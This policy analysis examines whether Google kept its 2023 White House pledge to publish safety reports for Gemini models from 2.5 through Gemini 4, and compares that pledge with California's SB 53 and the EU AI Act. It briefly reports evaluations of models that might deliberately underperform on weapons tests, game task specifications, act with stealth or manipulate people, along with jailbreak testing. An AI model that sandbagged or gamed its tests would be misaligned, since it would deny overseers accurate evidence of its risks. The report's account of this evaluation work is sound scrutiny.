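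Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME, having left those names out of its reports. But the UK institute had received the model only after its public release on 25 March. In the replies that TIME and Nolan reported, Google did not define deployment or give a timeline for future reports.

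Neither article mentions a similar complaint from a US legislator, although the 2023 pledge was made in Washington.

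## What has Google published since, and does the pledge still apply?

From August 2025, Google generally had a model card ready when it released a major model to the public. It published long safety reports less often, with one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and a much longer one for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The pledge is probably still in force, although newer rules in California and the European Union now require part of what Google promised.

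| Model | Release | Card date in Google's index | Long safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, for subscribers | 1 August 2025 | None of its own; the card refers to the 2.5 technical report |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None on Google's safety page in late July 2026 |
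| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Probably 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | None on Google's safety page in late July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 for selected cyber defenders, 13 October more widely | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | November 2026 | No entry on 23 November | Possibly Argon's |

Google's index shows when the company last updated each card, so a card may have first come out earlier than its listed date, but not later. A card last updated on launch day was therefore out by then, unlike the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out three weeks late.

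If the pledge covers only models that beat every rival at their release, 3 Pro and Argon are the clearest candidates. Google tested 3 Pro as a new frontier model and introduced Argon as "our frontier model". Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer reasoning about hard problems, is also a plausible candidate. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, Google reported strong results in coding, science, knowledge and reasoning, and compared the model with rivals such as xAI's Grok 4.

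The case that the pledge covers Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as "Google's most advanced model for complex tasks", which compares it only with other Google models. That would bring it under the September 2023 wording but not necessarily the July wording that Google signed.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is the hardest model to classify. Unlike 2.5 Flash, it had no stronger Pro model in its series, since the index has no entry for a 3.5 Pro. Every general-purpose Gemini model that Google added to the index between 3.1 Pro in February and Argon in October was a Flash or Flash-Lite model, so Google's newest work appeared in the Flash line for much of 2026. If the threshold stays where it was in July 2023, the pledge covers all the models in the table.

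### Gemini 3 Pro

Google published two documents on Gemini 3 Pro. One was Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which the company said contained more essential information than its earlier cards, including on training data and intended uses. The pledge's heading includes reporting appropriate uses, so the card was a step toward meeting the pledge.

The other was Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers only severe risks. Google dated it November 2025, the month it released the model. Users of 2.5 Pro had waited more than a month for results of this kind.

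Google found that 3 Pro had reached none of Google's critical capability levels but had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as 2.5 Pro had. 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, while 2.5 Pro had solved six in June. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set built by Google from start to finish.

Experts found the model's answers about weapons accurate and occasionally usable, but not new or complete enough to be much help to someone with low to medium resources. The model mostly saved time by collecting public information. Its answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and usable, but added little to what was already on the web.

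The model was more manipulative than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. It did better than the 2.5 models on AI research tasks but remained well below the alert threshold. It passed three of 11 situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests.

The most debatable result concerns biological and other weapons. Google disclosed in the report that 2.5 Deep Think had passed the alert threshold in this area, and that Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model had not. Gemini 3 Pro then did not trigger the alert, although it beat Deep Think on a set of biology questions about planning DNA-cloning experiments.

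Deep Think set off the alert and 3 Pro didn't because Google had changed its method. Under version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, Google estimates how much additional harm a model would cause in the real world and puts less weight on what the model knows. There is a good argument for this, because knowing the answers to a virology exam is different from being able to do the laboratory work. To help judge the gap, Google considered preliminary results from a randomized trial run by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. But the trial included 2.5 Pro, not 3 Pro. The change also makes it impossible to compare Deep Think and 3 Pro by their alerts alone. Someone who tried would wrongly conclude that 3 Pro, the newer model, knew less about weapons.

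Google also used outside testers, who chose their own methods. Those testing for chemical and biological risks found that 3 Pro could save trained users time but gave untrained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Those testing for radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google said these findings informed its decision on whether the model had reached a critical level. This was an improvement on 2.5 Pro, whose outside testing came late. The testers used an earlier version of 3 Pro, which Google judged to have materially the same capabilities as the final one.

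Google did not name these testers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that readers had no way to check whether they were reputable. He argued that well-known testers could at least confirm Google's basic account on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer. A few months earlier, however, Google had given TIME the names of three outside testers of Gemini 2.5. As with 2.5 Pro, the complaint is stronger under the Seoul commitments than under the White House pledge, which doesn't require companies to name testers.

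### No long report for Gemini 3.1 or 3.5

Google appears not to have published a long safety report of its own for either of the next models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. On its *Frontier safety* page, Google DeepMind directs visitors to its safety reports for "full results" and to its model cards for summaries. On 29 July 2026 the page linked to only one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro, although the model card for 3.1 Pro had been out for more than five months and the one for 3.5 Flash for two months.

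Google's framework allows this in some cases. In the 3 Pro report, Google said it would assess the risks of a later version again only if that version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Google's policy is to publish one technical report per model family, and it could also treat everything from 3 Pro to 3.8 Flash as one family. A report from November 2025 would then have counted for models released as late as September 2026.

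That is a long time for one safety report to remain representative. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a summary on a site that tracks companies' policies, Google disclosed in the 3.1 Pro card that the model had also passed the cyber alert threshold, so users got at least the main result. The pledge calls for a report but sets no length, so a sufficiently detailed card would satisfy it. Users mostly lose the evidence behind the result, such as how the company tested the model and how close the model came to the next threshold.

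### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), describing it as "rolling out soon". Google initially gave access only to selected cyber defenders, through the Fairwind Program, so that they could find flaws first. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that these defenders received the model without its usual cyber guardrails, and that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026).

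Google released the model more widely on 13 October. That day it also updated the model card and published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on its approach to safety. Its long report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), is dated October.

The 13 days between the two releases are not comparable to the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google called "experimental" but let anyone use. Google limited access to Argon to people it had vetted, which is not a public release in the ordinary sense, and it could brief those people privately. So the pledge probably did not require a report until 13 October.

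The Argon report is more than 90 pages long, far longer than the 2.5 Pro card. Much of the extra length goes to subjects that Google's earlier reports treated briefly or not at all:

- Google assessed how well Argon's safeguards resist jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology, which is the kind of adversarial testing the pledge calls for.
- It considered whether the model might recognize a weapons test and deliberately do badly. If a model did that, its low scores would be worthless as reassurance.
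- It assessed cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", in which a model meets the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. This comes closer to testing how a model tends to behave, which the Future of Life Institute had found missing for 2.5 Pro.
- It described its own controls on the model, including monitoring after launch and the terms of the Fairwind Program.

The report also uses "tracked capability levels", a new type of threshold that Google DeepMind added to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026, alongside the critical capability levels. One of the tracked levels in the current framework covers stealth and situational awareness, which Google had treated as an exploratory area in the 3 Pro report.

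Google's main findings were that AI had not significantly sped up its AI research and development from end to end, and that it was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

The report's frontier safety section covers misuse and loss of control, so it can't satisfy the pledge's requirement on fairness and bias. Google would need to include fairness and bias findings elsewhere in the report or in the model card.

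### Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Google released three more Gemini 4 models in November. On 29 October, before Carbon's general release, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* (Dent, 2026) reported that the model had top benchmark scores in areas such as cybersecurity and coding. Google presented Hydrogen as a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), dated 12 November. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), dated 18 November, Google promised "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost.

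On 23 November, Google's index listed a card for Argon but none for the other three. Those three may still have had cards, since Google could have published them elsewhere or been slow to update the index. Google could also have covered all three in Argon's documents, under its policy of one long report per family.

Hydrogen and Neon were probably out of scope anyway. Google promoted them mainly on speed or price, and "frontier-level" suggests Neon equals the best models, whereas the pledge covers only models that surpass them. Carbon is a more serious case. A model that leads in coding and cybersecurity is not necessarily more powerful overall, but dangerous-capability results matter a great deal in those areas. If Carbon is better at hacking than Argon, the Argon results alone would understate Carbon's risks.

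### The 2025 Transparency Index

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford University researchers score AI developers on how much they disclose. The December 2025 edition is useful mainly for checking the content of what Google has published. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google earned five of the 20 points available for disclosures about training data.

Google got points for explaining how website owners can keep their pages out of its training data, how it tells users about the use of their data, why it processes data, and which models generate its artificial training data and for what purpose. It got none for the amount of data, the mix of languages or the sources it licenses. The scoring was strict. Google lost the point for how it acquires data partly because it introduced its list with "for example", which left it unclear whether the list was complete.

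Google defended several of its refusals by arguing that details of the training data could help attackers poison it. The White House pledge does not require any of this information, so Google's low score on training data is compatible with the six out of seven that Wang and colleagues gave it on the reporting pledge. Like their study, the index doesn't measure timing, so it can't show whether Google had begun to publish its reports more promptly.

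### Have new laws replaced the pledge?

The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. There are two main candidates.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Google easily meets the revenue test and very likely meets the computing one, though it got no point in the Stanford index for disclosing how much computing power it used.

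SB 53 requires these companies to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. A model card can serve as the report. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large company must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to name the evaluators. Catastrophic risks include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

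A company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The pledge has no equivalent rule for results a company withholds.

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and lets the European Commission fine their developers from 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including adversarially, and reduce any "systemic" risks. Google signed the code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Under the code, a company sends a detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The company publishes only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

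| | Reporting pledge | SB 53 | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | By deployment | By market release for the AI Office; none for the public summary |
| Severe risks | Results of evaluations | Summary of assessments and results | High-level public summary, where necessary |
| Limitations | Significant limits on performance | Intended uses and restrictions | Information for businesses that build on the model |
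| Fairness and bias | Discussion of effects | No specific requirement | No specific public requirement |
| Adversarial testing | Results | No specific requirement | Testing required, but no separate public results |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The case that the pledge has lapsed depends on the second row. Severe risks were a central concern in 2023, and SB 53 now requires much the same information and sets a deadline and a penalty. The clause refers to "substantially" the same issues, so the match doesn't have to be perfect.

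But the gaps are in things Google explicitly promised the public. Google could comply with SB 53 without publishing anything on bias, ordinary performance limits or the success rate of jailbreaks. The EU rules cover more of these subjects, but much of the information goes to regulators and business customers. The clause also applies to all eight commitments together, including those on marking AI-generated content and researching societal risks, which SB 53 does not address. Companies that made a promise to the US president may well have had federal regulations in mind, in which case neither a state law nor a European one would end the pledge. On balance, the pledge still applies, though SB 53 now matters more for severe risks.

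Neither law helps Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released and documented before either applied. Deep Think came out one day before the EU rules took effect. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model in the table to fall under them, and its safety report echoes their language in describing Google's "systemic risk assessment". The title of the Argon report also resembles the code's name for the document that companies must send to the AI Office. The new rules may therefore explain some of the improvement in Google's reports better than the 2023 pledge does.

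Google may also have published its report on Argon too late under SB 53, a question the pledge doesn't raise. Under that law, a company deploys a model when it makes it available for a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The release to cyber defenders on 30 September looks like deployment, because they were using Argon to secure software. If so, Google needed to publish a transparency report that day, not on 13 October. The index date doesn't show whether an earlier version of the card was already online.
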